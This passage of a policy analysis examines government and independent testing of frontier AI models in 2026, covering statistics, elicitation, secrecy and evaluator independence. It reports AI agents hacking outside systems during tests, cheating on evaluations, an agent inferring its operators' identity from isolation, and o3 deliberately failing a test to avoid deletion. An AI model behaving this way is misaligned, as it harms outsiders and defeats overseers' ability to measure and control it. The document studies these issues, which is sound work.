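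The software project's human maintainer rejected the malicious code, and AISI's investigation found no real-world harm. AISI admits that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that this depended on people being vigilant. The programmer Simon Willison found the attacks "entirely unsurprising", given the open internet connection and the missing classifiers. His criticism of the set-up is fair, but five of the seven models never attacked anyone in 44 runs under those conditions, so the set-up alone doesn't explain the attacks.

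Developers' tests had already affected outsiders by accident. Anthropic has identified four incidents, including the break-ins at three companies, in cyber evaluations built by the same outside partner. The partner had misconfigured the set-up, so the models had access to the open internet even though their instructions described a simulation without it. Anthropic then searched its records for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million transcripts flagged by the search. The review found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. This is somewhat reassuring, but the result depends on one of Anthropic's own models recognising misconduct by others.

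OpenAI had its own cases, including the July break-in at Hugging Face. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported another in August, which OpenAI's testing partner Irregular had found. In September the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, confirmed that an OpenAI agent had broken into the statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and accessed non-public files. Meta, Google and Moonshot have also disclosed rogue behaviour by agents.

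### What this asks of a government tester

AISI now requires its testers to justify internet access for each evaluation instead of granting it by default. It is adding network controls to its cyber ranges and introducing monitoring that can block out-of-scope actions as they happen. It is also checking that models can solve each task by the intended route, and searching earlier evaluations for similar behaviour it may have missed. AISI (2026) says that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

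These controls make some tests less realistic. A real attacker can download tools and look things up, so a model without internet access may perform below its true ability. Testers can supply the tools in advance or simulate part of the internet, as AISI did for the Astra test, but both take work and may leave out something an attacker would use. For the most capable models, the loss of realism is probably worth accepting, because testing without these controls would expose people to a risk they never agreed to.

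Isolation also limits the damage from ordinary mistakes. The set-up error in AISI's Zero Energy tests gave the models more access to internal systems than intended. But Mathur reports that AISI ran those tests with the internet off, so the models could not reach anyone outside. With a connection, a similar error could have exposed a stranger's computer.

State testers also have secrets to protect. In April 2026 AISI reported on an AI agent it had placed in an isolated environment on its research platform. Despite AISI's initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred the identity of one of its human operators and worked out a timeline of some of the institute's research. For a body that tests models using intelligence about hostile groups, such a leak could be as serious as an attack on an outsider.

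A government that passes these duties to a contractor can't assume the contractor has met them. All four of Anthropic's incidents involved a single partner, so one supplier's mistake can affect many tests, possibly at several companies. A public body that buys a test environment from a supplier should do its own check of the network connection before it removes a model's safeguards.

When prevention fails, testers need to tell the people affected. AISI notified GitHub, the platform that hosted the software project, and worked with it to remove what the agents had left behind and warn the users the agents had contacted. AISI published its account a week after discovering the problem and said it intended to have METR carry out an independent review. British and American testers have a practical reason to be this open, because a developer that doubts their ability to contain a model without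 safeguards can decline to supply it.

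## What a test result can and cannot establish

A model that breaks into a simulated hospital network has shown that it can do so with the tools, time and starting position the testers gave it. If it fails, it may still be capable of the attack, because a better prompt, a larger budget or a more skilled tester might have changed the outcome. A successful break-in can therefore justify a precaution almost on its own, but testers can't conclude from a failed one that precautions are unnecessary.

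Even a success needs checking, because a model can appear to solve a task without having the skill. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes models that searched the internet for solutions, or probed the test software for the answer, instead of doing the hacking. Five models tried this in between 7.8 per cent (Mythos Preview) and 14.1 per cent (GPT-5.4) of their runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. AISI's staff read the records of runs before publishing capability results, and as far as the institute knows, cheating has not inflated any of them. But cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol significantly affected METR's evaluation of that model.

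### The argument over early warning

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) made an early and detailed case for testing models for dangerous abilities. The group that wrote it included researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. General-purpose models acquire abilities in training that their developers neither intended nor foresaw, so someone has to test for the dangerous ones. Under the group's plan, a developer would test smaller models before a large training run, then test the new model at intervals during the run and again before and after launch. A worrying result could lead the developer to delay training, change its methods or restrict the release.

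Under one proposed rule for interpreting test results, a developer should treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it uses them harmfully by itself. Testers then don't have to estimate how likely misuse is, for example by predicting how many gangs want to attack hospitals. The developer has to show that its safeguards are strong enough to prevent the harm.

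Shevlane and colleagues called evaluation necessary but not sufficient, and gave several reasons to doubt a reassuring result. Testers may miss an ability that is discovered later. GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers showed that getting it to reason step by step significantly improved its performance. A model might also deliberately behave well during a test, or eventually cause harm in a way the testers never considered. They also worried that developers would trust the results too much and release dangerous models.

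In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), Barnett and Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, argued that more thorough testing would not solve these problems. In their view, tests establish a lower bound on a model's capabilities but never an upper bound, because nobody has a principled way to tell whether testers have found them all.

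In principle, if testers are better than any likely attacker at getting dangerous help from a model and still fail, attackers will probably fail too. Testers can gain that advantage by using a version of the model without safeguards or by training it further on the dangerous task. They lose it if someone steals the model's weights or the developer publishes them. This argument is fairly convincing for a small criminal gang and much less so for a hostile state. It doesn't work for harm that a model causes by itself, because the model might use an ability that no human found.

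Barnett and Thiergart also doubted that tests would give enough warning. Developers hope to see milder "precursor" abilities first and act before the dangerous ones appear, but the two could arrive close together or at the same time. AISI's results in cyber security are more encouraging so far. Models solved apprentice-level tasks before expert ones, and about a year passed between the first success on an expert-level task and the first completed cyber range. But a year gives a hospital little time to replace old computers, and in biology the milder abilities may not appear well before the dangerous ones.

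Both sides want testing alongside other precautions. They differ mainly on how far decisions should rely on a good result. Barnett and Thiergart would not make evaluations the main basis for policy, and they describe a bad result as marking "the latest point at which action must be taken". Their *Declare and Justify* (2024) proposed that regulation based on tests should require developers to state and justify their assumptions, and to stop development if they can't. Regulators could require developers to state their assumptions without adopting the requirement to stop.

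By 2026 much of this criticism had become mainstream. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap" between models' test results before release and their performance in the real world. Many tests don't measure the ability they are meant to measure, good scores don't reliably predict behaviour in use, and testers can't anticipate every way a model might fail. The report also warns that governments may adopt useless or harmful rules if they act on thin evidence, but leave people exposed if they wait for better evidence.

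### How much a small number of runs can show

Mythos Preview finished AISI's simulated company network in 3 of 10 attempts. This gives an estimated success rate of 30 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 7 to 65 per cent. If the true rate were 7 per cent, a model would succeed three or more times in only about one in 40 ten-attempt tests. If it were 65 per cent, three or fewer successes would be about as rare. A gang paying for each attempt would need an average of about 15 attempts per success at the low end of the interval and fewer than two at the high end.

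Small samples make comparisons even harder. A newer version of the same model finished the network in 6 of 10 attempts. If the two versions were equally good and had nine successes between them, chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about 37 per cent of the time. Consistent results are more informative. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts on Zero Energy, which implies a true success rate of at least about 74 per cent under that test's conditions.

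The common textbook formula for confidence intervals works badly with few runs. For 3 successes in 10 it gives about 2 to 58 per cent. For no successes it gives 0 per cent with no margin of error, although ten failures don't prove that a model can never succeed. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends other methods for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions, including the Wilson interval, which gives 11 to 60 per cent for 3 successes in 10.

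A result of zero is the easiest to overinterpret. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) traces the classic warning to Hanley and Lippman-Hand, who stressed in 1983 that seeing no events does not mean the risk is zero. If an event has probability *p* in each run, the chance of *n* runs without it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5 per cent gives an upper limit for *p* of roughly 3 divided by *n*. A model that never misbehaves in 100 test runs could therefore have a misbehaviour rate of up to about 3 per cent.

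Suppose that a model reveals dangerous information once in every 1,000 uses. A test of 100 runs would miss this about 90 per cent of the time (0.999¹⁰⁰). Once the model is public, a million uses would produce about 1,000 such failures. The table shows how slowly more testing reduces the chance of missing the problem.

| Runs without a failure | Highest failure rate still plausible (95% limit) | Chance of missing a failure that occurs once in 1,000 runs |
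|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 99% |
| 100 | 3% | 90% |
| 520 | 0.57% | 59% |
| 2,100 | 0.14% | 12% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 5% |

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) reviewed eight sets of harmful requests used to test refusals, the largest of which contains 2,100. Seven are large enough to detect a failure rate of one in 100 with 95 per cent reliability, but none is large enough to do so for a rate of one in 1,000. The paper recommends that when a test finds no failures, developers also publish the upper limit on the failure rate, which would require nothing extra of them.

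Thousands of attempts on a cyber range cost far more than thousands of simple requests. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost of $168 per run, 3,000 runs on Zero Energy would cost roughly half a million dollars. AISI has released a tool, optstop, that continues a test where the result is still uncertain and stops it where the estimate is precise or stable enough. This saves money, but measuring rare events still requires many runs.

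Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict rare failures before seeing them. They estimated the probability, however small, that each test question would produce the unwanted behaviour. The largest of these probabilities rose predictably as they added questions, so they could extrapolate to about 1,000 times as many questions. The method is promising for ordinary use, where real questions resemble the test questions.

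This calculation is less reliable against attackers, who choose the requests most likely to work. Like the other calculations here, it assumes that test runs are independent and come from the same mix as real use. The runs in AISI's July 2026 incident, for example, were not fully independent. The true uncertainty is usually larger than the calculated interval.

### What it means to pass or fail

The chance that a failed model is really dangerous depends on how common dangerous models are, as well as on the quality of the test. Suppose that 10 per cent of models are dangerous, and that a test catches 80 per cent of those but wrongly flags 10 per cent of the rest. Out of 1,000 models, the results would be:

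| | Fail | Pass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Not dangerous | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 170 | 830 | 1,000 |

Of the 170 models that fail, 80 are dangerous, or about 47 per cent. Of the 830 that pass, 20 are dangerous, or about 2.4 per cent. Across all 1,000 models the figure is 10 per cent, so a model that passes is about a quarter as likely to be dangerous as an untested one, and a model that fails is nearly five times as likely. A failed model is still slightly more likely to be harmless than dangerous, so a government with these numbers would have good reason to investigate it closely before banning it.

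A model that completes a hacking task has shown that it can do that task, but it may still pose little danger if the task was unrealistic or criminals already had equally good tools. The false alarms in the example are mistakes about the danger, so they can occur even when the test measures the ability perfectly.

Passing the same test becomes less reassuring as more models gain dangerous abilities. If half of all models were dangerous, about 18 per cent of those that passed would be dangerous, compared with 2.4 per cent in the earlier example. Governments would need better tests to make a pass as reassuring as it was before. They also don't know what share of dangerous models their present tests catch, because measuring it would require a set of models already known to be dangerous.

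### Testers who don't get the best from a model

If testers elicit a model's abilities poorly, a government relying on their results can badly underestimate what a competent attacker could do with the model. Barnett and Thiergart recount that GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5 per cent of a set of memory flaws in a test called CyberSecEval 2. When Google's Project Naptime gave the model better supporting software, its score rose to 71 per cent with one attempt per flaw and 100 per cent with several.

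Newer evidence suggests that results also depend on how many tokens a model may use. AISI estimated that raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens let the best models complete cyber tasks that would take an expert about 14 hours, up from about 2. The larger budget also made the past year's upward trend in task length about 60 per cent steeper. Because the longest tasks need the most tokens, a low budget prevents models from finishing the tasks that matter most for a complex attack. No model that AISI tested could finish The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens.

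AISI and Irregular found that each doubling of the budget adds roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate, so each further gain takes about twice as much extra budget as the one before. It is less clear whether the gains eventually stop. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found no plateau among seven models on two cyber ranges, but MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* reports that performance levels off past a certain number of tokens. The type of task may explain some of the difference. AISI found that models reached a plateau quickly on health questions, and it thinks extra computing time helps most when a model can check its own work, for example by running a program.

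The best way to check whether a small budget caused a model to fail is to test it at several budgets and publish the score at each one. If the score has stopped rising as the budget grows, the budget is much less likely to be the cause, although better software or further training could still change the result. Testers can also aim for a more achievable standard than finding a model's limit. To judge the risk from criminal gangs, for example, they need to spend more and know more than a gang would.

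### Models that hold back

A model might also deliberately perform below its true ability, even if the testers make no mistakes. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* describes a 2025 experiment in which OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research gave OpenAI's o3 model a chemistry test containing a hidden note that high-scoring models would be deleted. The model worked out all the correct answers and then deliberately submitted a failing set. The result shows that a model can underperform on purpose, but the experimenters had created the motive, so it doesn't show that models commonly do this in government tests.

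*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether evaluators would notice models sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming on tests. Researchers from AISI, Anthropic and the non-profit FAR.AI split into two teams. One team trained five models, two of which performed badly on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. It gave the three honest models odd habits, such as switching languages, to make the sandbaggers harder to find. The second team had 160 working hours to find the sandbaggers by reading transcripts, trying different prompts and examining the models' internal activity. It classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and mistaking all three honest models for sandbaggers.

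The second team then got another 80 hours and permission to train the models. Training on a single correct answer to a test question restored the sandbaggers' full performance. It sometimes improved the honest models too, so the team still classified only two of the five correctly. Failing to tell sandbaggers from honest models matters less in a capability evaluation, because the tester wants to know what the model can do, not why it did badly before.

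This is a good reason for government testers to ask permission to train the models they test. Training may not work as well on a model that develops its own reasons to hold back. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that such a model could be harder to expose than one with a password. Barnett and Thiergart add that testers can't supply a correct answer for a task no human knows how to do. In the example with 1,000 models, if sandbagging reduced the number of dangerous models caught from 80 to 40, about 7 per cent of the models that passed would be dangerous.

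### Models that recognise a test

Models are now fairly good at telling tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench* (2026), Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues asked twelve models to distinguish 413 records of tests from 333 records of real conversations and coding work. The score is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test record as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing would give 50 per cent. The twelve models scored between 76 and 89 per cent. For each of the three developers of closed models, the newest model scored higher than its tested predecessors.

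The researchers asked the models directly whether they were being tested, so the scores show that models can recognise tests, but not how often they think about this unprompted. Searching a model's written reasoning for remarks about testing can miss cases, because a model may recognise a test without writing that down.

A model that recognises a test could behave better because someone is watching, or worse because it thinks nobody will get hurt. Evidence on how much this matters is mixed. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that when Anthropic adjusted Claude Sonnet 4.5 to express less awareness of testing, the model in some cases became more likely to misbehave when it had a tempting opportunity. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites one study in which adding or removing thoughts about testing changed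 how often models acted covertly, and another in which it had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight models. The effect may be greater on actions than on answers, but it's too early to rely on that.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to assess a model's alignment, or how well its behaviour matched what its developer intended, because the model seemed to recognise the test. Declining is better than publishing a reassuring result that the evaluator doesn't believe, but it leaves the government without an answer when it may need one.

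*The Evaluation Differential* (2026) suggests limiting the claim to the conditions tested. For example, a tester might report that a model stayed within its permissions in an office simulation that it probably recognised as one, and make no claim about real offices. Testers with access to the model's internal activity can also suppress the signs of recognition and rerun the test. If the behaviour stays the same, the original result becomes more credible.

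### Changes after a test

A test result applies to one version of a model with one set of tools. AISI's results for two versions of Mythos Preview show how quickly a finding can become outdated. Even if the developer changes nothing, outsiders may build better software around the model. The jump from 5 to 71 per cent in the GPT-4 Turbo tests required no change to the model.

De Mooy's *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026) points to two further gaps. Inexpensive training after the main training run can give a model new abilities without pushing it over a threshold based on computing power. Developers also increasingly combine several models into systems that share memory, tools and permissions, while current reviews mostly cover one model at a time. De Mooy wants reviews to include the combined systems too. Testers can't try every combination, so they would probably have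 to choose a few common ones.

Shevlane and colleagues recommend testing again after significant updates and adjusting the release as evidence accumulates. Nobody can recall an open-weight model once it is published, so testers would need to anticipate what others might do with it and try further training beforehand. Barnett and Thiergart would also set danger thresholds well below the level that would cause concern if tests were perfect. The right safety margin is hard to choose, and a wide one would restrict some models that never become dangerous.

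### Differences between the test and the world

The format of a question can change the result. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) found that measured safety can differ by about 5 to 20 percentage points between test formats. The size of the gap was unpredictable, so a tester can't estimate how safely a model will behave as an agent by subtracting a standard amount from its multiple-choice score. The paper recommends testing models in each form in which companies plan to use them.

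A realistic test format helps only if the content is realistic too. AISI's cyber ranges have so far lacked active defenders, so a model's success there is weaker evidence that it could breach a well-guarded company. The *International AI Safety Report* describes models that, after being trained to sound warm, became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice. Their scores on standard tests stayed similar, so a developer looking only at those scores would have seen little reason for concern.

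Developers can also improve a score without improving the model. Shevlane and colleagues compare this with the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which cars performed well mainly when regulators were testing them. Developers can also inflate a score by accident if test questions end up in the training data. Governments can reduce this risk by keeping some questions private. They can also check old predictions against what models later did in real use. Such checks are feasible in cyber security, where attacks are common enough to study, but much harder in biology.

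### Harms that nobody thought to test

A test provides almost no evidence about harms it was not designed to find. AISI's July 2026 exercise was a routine test of hacking ability, and the institute learned that real people had been attacked only because its security team noticed unusual traffic. If the network had been isolated, the same test could have produced ordinary scores and no warning.

Attackers may also find gaps that look obvious afterwards. The *International AI Safety Report* notes that rewriting harmful requests in the past tense got around some models' safety training. Barnett and Thiergart raise the more speculative possibility that a model trained on both text and genetic data might identify a biological threat that no human has considered, in which case no expert would know to test for it.

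The best response is to give specialists some time to look for anything surprising without a fixed script, and to search the records of other tests for unexpected behaviour, as AISI began to do after the July incident. Testers can also publish a list of what they did not test. This would make it harder for a company to present a clean result on cyber attacks as evidence that a model is safe in general, though it would not find new harms.

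### Help that people could get elsewhere

A model can have a dangerous ability and still add little danger if attackers already have tools that are just as good. Most of AISI's cyber tests measure what a model can do by itself, with no comparison group, so they can't measure uplift. A controlled trial can measure it, but the 2025 laboratory trial with 153 novices was too small to rule out either a large benefit or no benefit.

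How much danger a new model appears to add also depends on which existing tools it is compared with. Suppose that 2 per cent of novices could complete a harmful task with the internet alone, 8 per cent with a free open-weight model and 10 per cent with a new closed model. The new model makes success five times as likely as with the internet alone, but only a quarter more likely than with the open model. The first comparison measures how much AI has added to the danger, and the second measures how much a government could prevent by restricting this one release.

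The second figure can shrink quickly, because open-weight models perform about as well as closed ones did months before. Testers should therefore report both comparisons and say when they made them. A small difference from the latest open model is a fair reason not to restrict one product, but some response is still needed, because the hospital faces attackers who are five times as likely to succeed as they were with the internet alone.

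### Claims that a test can support

The support a test gives a claim depends on how the claim is worded. In the table, "strong" assumes that the testers did their work well, and "none" means that a behavioural test could not establish the claim even if they did.

| Claim | Support | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| This version can complete this task with these tools and this budget | Strong | Someone has checked that the model did not cheat |
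| An attacker can defeat these safeguards | Strong | One repeatable jailbreak is enough |
| A model misbehaves less than once in 100 runs of this test | Strong | At least 300 independent runs without a failure |
| The model helps novices more than existing tools do | Strong from a large controlled trial, weak from test scores | The choice of comparison |
| One model is more capable than another | Weak after ten runs each, stronger after many | Equal conditions and budgets |
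| Criminals with modest resources could not use the model for this attack | Weak | Testers had more skill, money and access than the criminals |
| The model will behave in real use as it did in the test | Weak | How realistic the test was, and whether the model recognised it |
| The next version will have the same limits | Weak | How much the developer changes |
| No one could ever get the model to do this | None | Better tools or training may draw out more |
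| The model has no dangerous abilities | None | Testers can't cover every kind of harm |

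## Independence, secrecy and capacity of the testing bodies

Even the best-supported claims about a model depend on the testers having done their work well. Outsiders can rarely repeat the tests, because they lack the model, the tasks or both, so their trust in a result depends on what they know about the body that produced it. A small team may have missed something, and a team whose superiors want a certain answer may have left something out. Others are unlikely to notice either problem if the testing method is secret.

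### What the testers can afford

CAISSI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget, according to a November 2026 investigation by the Associated Press. That would put the British budget at around $80 million. The Associated Press doesn't explain what the American figure covers, and CAISSI can borrow specialists from other agencies through its TRAINS Taskforce, so the two bodies may differ less in capacity than in funding. The difference in capacity is probably still large, since CAISSI has also lost staff.

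The costs of some published tests suggest what CAISI can do with its $10 million allocation. The 2025 laboratory trial with 153 novices cost $1.9 million, so two such trials a year would take 38 per cent of the allocation. Computing time is cheaper, and three thousand runs on AISI's Zero Energy range, enough to detect fairly rare events, would take about 5 per cent. The shortage of skilled people is harder to fix, because AISI needed five months and outside specialists to build that one range, and staff then have to read the records of what the models did.

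Private evaluators have more money to hire such people. METR announced in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, equal to seven years of CAISSI's allocation. Anthropic and the consultancy Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for independent evaluation, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Spread evenly, that would be at least $200 million a year from each company, compared with about $10 million a year for CAISSI.

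State testers' main advantage is secret intelligence, and they need security clearances to use it. The NSA has plenty of cleared staff, and CAISI's agreements with developers allow classified testing. AISI works with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of an intelligence agency. The EU AI Office is in a weaker position because national security remains the member states' responsibility, and the office depends on what they choose to share. It can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model, which would help with a shortage of technical staff but not of intelligence about attackers.

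### CAISSI and the White House

CAISI has had no permanent director since July 2026. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, took over in April, and the White House asked him to resign within days. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that officials removed him after realising that he had worked for Anthropic. His successor, the former Energy Department official Chris Fall, left in July after three months. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that a Commerce Department official indicated that Fall's appointment had been temporary from the start. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, has since also served as the centre's acting head.

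One can reasonably object to putting a developer's former employee in charge of testing its models, but much of the relevant expertise is in the large companies, and directors can recuse themselves from decisions about a former employer. Some officials thought the real cause was the administration's feud with Anthropic. If they were right, the next director has reason to worry about how the White House will react to a finding.

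The centre also stopped publishing its assessments of models, though it continued testing internally. In June, officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, told it to pause publication while the administration implemented Executive Order 14409, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times. White House officials also told the centre to take down its announcement of the May agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. White House spokeswoman Liz Huston responded that "the entire administration is working closely together" and that Cairncross was protecting Americans while promoting innovation.

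Officials finished the order's framework at the start of August, but in November the Associated Press still described the centre's publications as stopped. Some of the centre's work has reached the public through partners, including a joint assessment of Kimi K3 with AISI in July and Scale AI's DualChem test in October. Neither is the centre's own report on a new American model, which an American hospital choosing software would most want to read.

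The Associated Press also reported in its November investigation that the White House had recently asked CAISSI officials to report informally to one of its offices. Its sources were two former government officials, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff. Critics worry that the White House could alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. The White House did not answer specific questions about CAISSI and pointed instead to Trump's new Super Intelligence Force and to a report on AI risks he has commissioned from his science advisers.

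This reporting shows that the White House can remove the centre's director and stop its reports, and that outsiders might never learn if someone changed a test result. It does not show that anyone has done so. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman, wants a law making the centre a permanent unit of NIST. That would make it harder to abolish, but protecting its findings would take further rules, such as a fixed term for the director and a duty to publish.

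### The NSA's double role

The Federation of American Scientists objects that Executive Order 14409 lets the director of the NSA both set the benchmark for covered frontier models and decide which models meet it. The NSA would therefore be applying a benchmark it helped design, including any mistakes in it. Other agencies help design the benchmark and advise on each decision, but they all belong to the same administration.

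The NSA may also have its own interest in the outcome. It collects foreign intelligence, and early access to a model that is good at breaking into networks could help it do that. Developers can provide some protection by setting conditions on how the government uses a covered model, but the public can't see those conditions or check whether the agency follows them.

The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) points out that a classified threshold may let the government widen or narrow its review without telling or consulting anyone. A developer whose model falls outside the threshold could have a similar model fall inside it a month later.

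### How much should be secret

The case for classifying the test tasks themselves is strong, since published tasks could help attackers and end up in models' training data. If the NSA builds a test from what it knows about a foreign hacking group, publishing the test could also reveal how the agency got that information.

Critics mostly object to the rules also being secret. Secret rules make mistakes harder to find and can favour the companies that have seen them. In September, more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish its framework, arguing that secrecy entrenches the largest developers. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that officials had shown the framework to selected companies in advance and largely left out smaller and open-source developers.

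A company that doesn't know the rules can't plan its launch around the review as informed competitors can, and it may promise customers a date it can't keep. This disadvantage is probably greatest for small companies with closed models. Open models are reportedly outside the framework, so their developers are less affected, at least until officials extend it to them.

De Mooy proposes a compromise based on export controls. For decades the American government published the technical limits above which its controls applied, such as the length of an encryption key, while keeping its assessment methods classified. It could do the same for AI by publishing the kinds of cyber ability that trigger a review and keeping the test tasks secret. She also wants yearly figures on how many models the government reviewed, how long the reviews took and what it decided.

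This would cost little, but developers could aim to stay just below a public threshold, and hacking ability is much harder to define than the length of a key. A precise definition would soon be out of date, and a vague one would leave officials nearly as much discretion as they have now. Publishing the yearly figures is easier to defend, because an attacker would gain almost nothing from knowing, for example, that the government reviewed eight models in an average of 20 days.

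The Federation of American Scientists also proposes that NIST, in consultation with the NSA and CISA, publish criteria for the trusted partners who get models early, describing the functions an organisation must perform to qualify. De Mooy put the number of organisations with early access at roughly 100 in August. Public criteria would let an excluded hospital network see whether it qualified. Attackers would also learn something from them about who holds the most capable models, but the government could publish the criteria without naming the partners.

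### Assessors outside the deciding agency

The Federation of American Scientists proposes bringing in federally funded research centres so that the body that writes the standard doesn't also judge models against it. These centres are non-profit laboratories, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, that already have secure buildings and technical staff. They work for the government under long-term contracts that restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. Cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision.

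The federation accepts that an extra assessor would take time and resources, but considers this manageable because the centres already work for the Defense Department. Time may be the bigger problem, since the order allows at most 30 days of access to a covered model and a second assessment of every model would use up some of it. If the centres instead checked the benchmark in advance, they could catch a badly set token budget or a misconfigured network without delaying any launch.

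These centres would be independent of the developers but not of the government, because the Defense Department pays them and the NSA is part of that department. They are better placed to catch technical mistakes than to resist political pressure.

A government could instead license private evaluators, much as states license financial auditors. It would set standards for skill and independence, and withdraw the licence of any firm that did poor work. This would let the government use the money and staff that private evaluators already have. It would still need enough of its own experts to judge the evaluators, and developers would probably pass the fees on to customers. Licensing wouldn't help much if developers could choose the most lenient licensed firm, so the government would have to assign evaluators to developers, or at least approve the choice.

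### Evaluators inside the companies

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged in September 2026 to embed independent evaluators in his company, and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Embedded evaluators work inside a developer with access comparable to an employee's. They can follow a model through training, talk to staff and examine models used only inside the company, which government testers rarely see. Later that month, the companies also agreed to outside auditors under the White House accord.

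AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter signed by more than 100 researchers and others, sets out what would make such work credible. Under its conditions, evaluators would have full editorial control, no significant other business with the developer and no payment that depends on their findings. On the day the letter appeared, Anthropic named Accenture as its first partner. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, the two companies have run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025, and Anthropic will pay for Accenture's evaluation work directly. Accenture doesn't seem to meet the letter's condition on other business, though it may still do the work well.

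METR's arrangement with Anthropic is closer to the original promise. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture.

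OpenAI announced its first four assessors on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Goodfire, which studies models' internal workings, will mainly help OpenAI's own researchers. The published terms of four arrangements at the two companies differ a great deal:

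| Evaluator and company | Scale | Main limit on publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff, with employee-like access | Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto findings |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Review of the biological and chemical chapter of one risk report | Anthropic must approve publication |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff for four months | Apollo can't use what employees say unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
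| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | Transluce can't publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |

Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two seem free to talk to employees. Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone OpenAI hasn't approved in advance. OpenAI replied that no standards for this work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, considers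 the four assessors good choices but concludes that the programme does not meet Altman's pledge, which seems right on the published terms.

Employees may also be afraid to talk to outside evaluators, who rely on them to learn where to look for problems. OpenAI dismissed three people in the autumn for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe the real reason was how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. Whoever is right, the dismissals give other employees a reason to keep quiet about problems they notice.

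Even when testers have good access, the public may not see the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely give its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR was able to disclose the redactions and describe the important ones, so its readers know how much they are taking on trust, while users of the classified American benchmark do not.

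Evaluators embedded in a company can therefore see things that government testers can't, but only while the company wants them there. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology non-profit, asked the Associated Press what role government testing plays if companies hire their own evaluators. Public bodies can still use secret intelligence in their tests and compare rival companies' models. Developers can't dismiss them, although in Britain and the United States they can refuse them access to a model.

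The two kinds of tester could also share their findings. Transluce will give its unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. If developers sent the same version to AISI or CAISI, cleared staff could check the evidence without revealing trade secrets to competitors. Developers would have to agree to this or be required to by law, and the public body would need enough staff to read the reports.

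## Access limits and release approval

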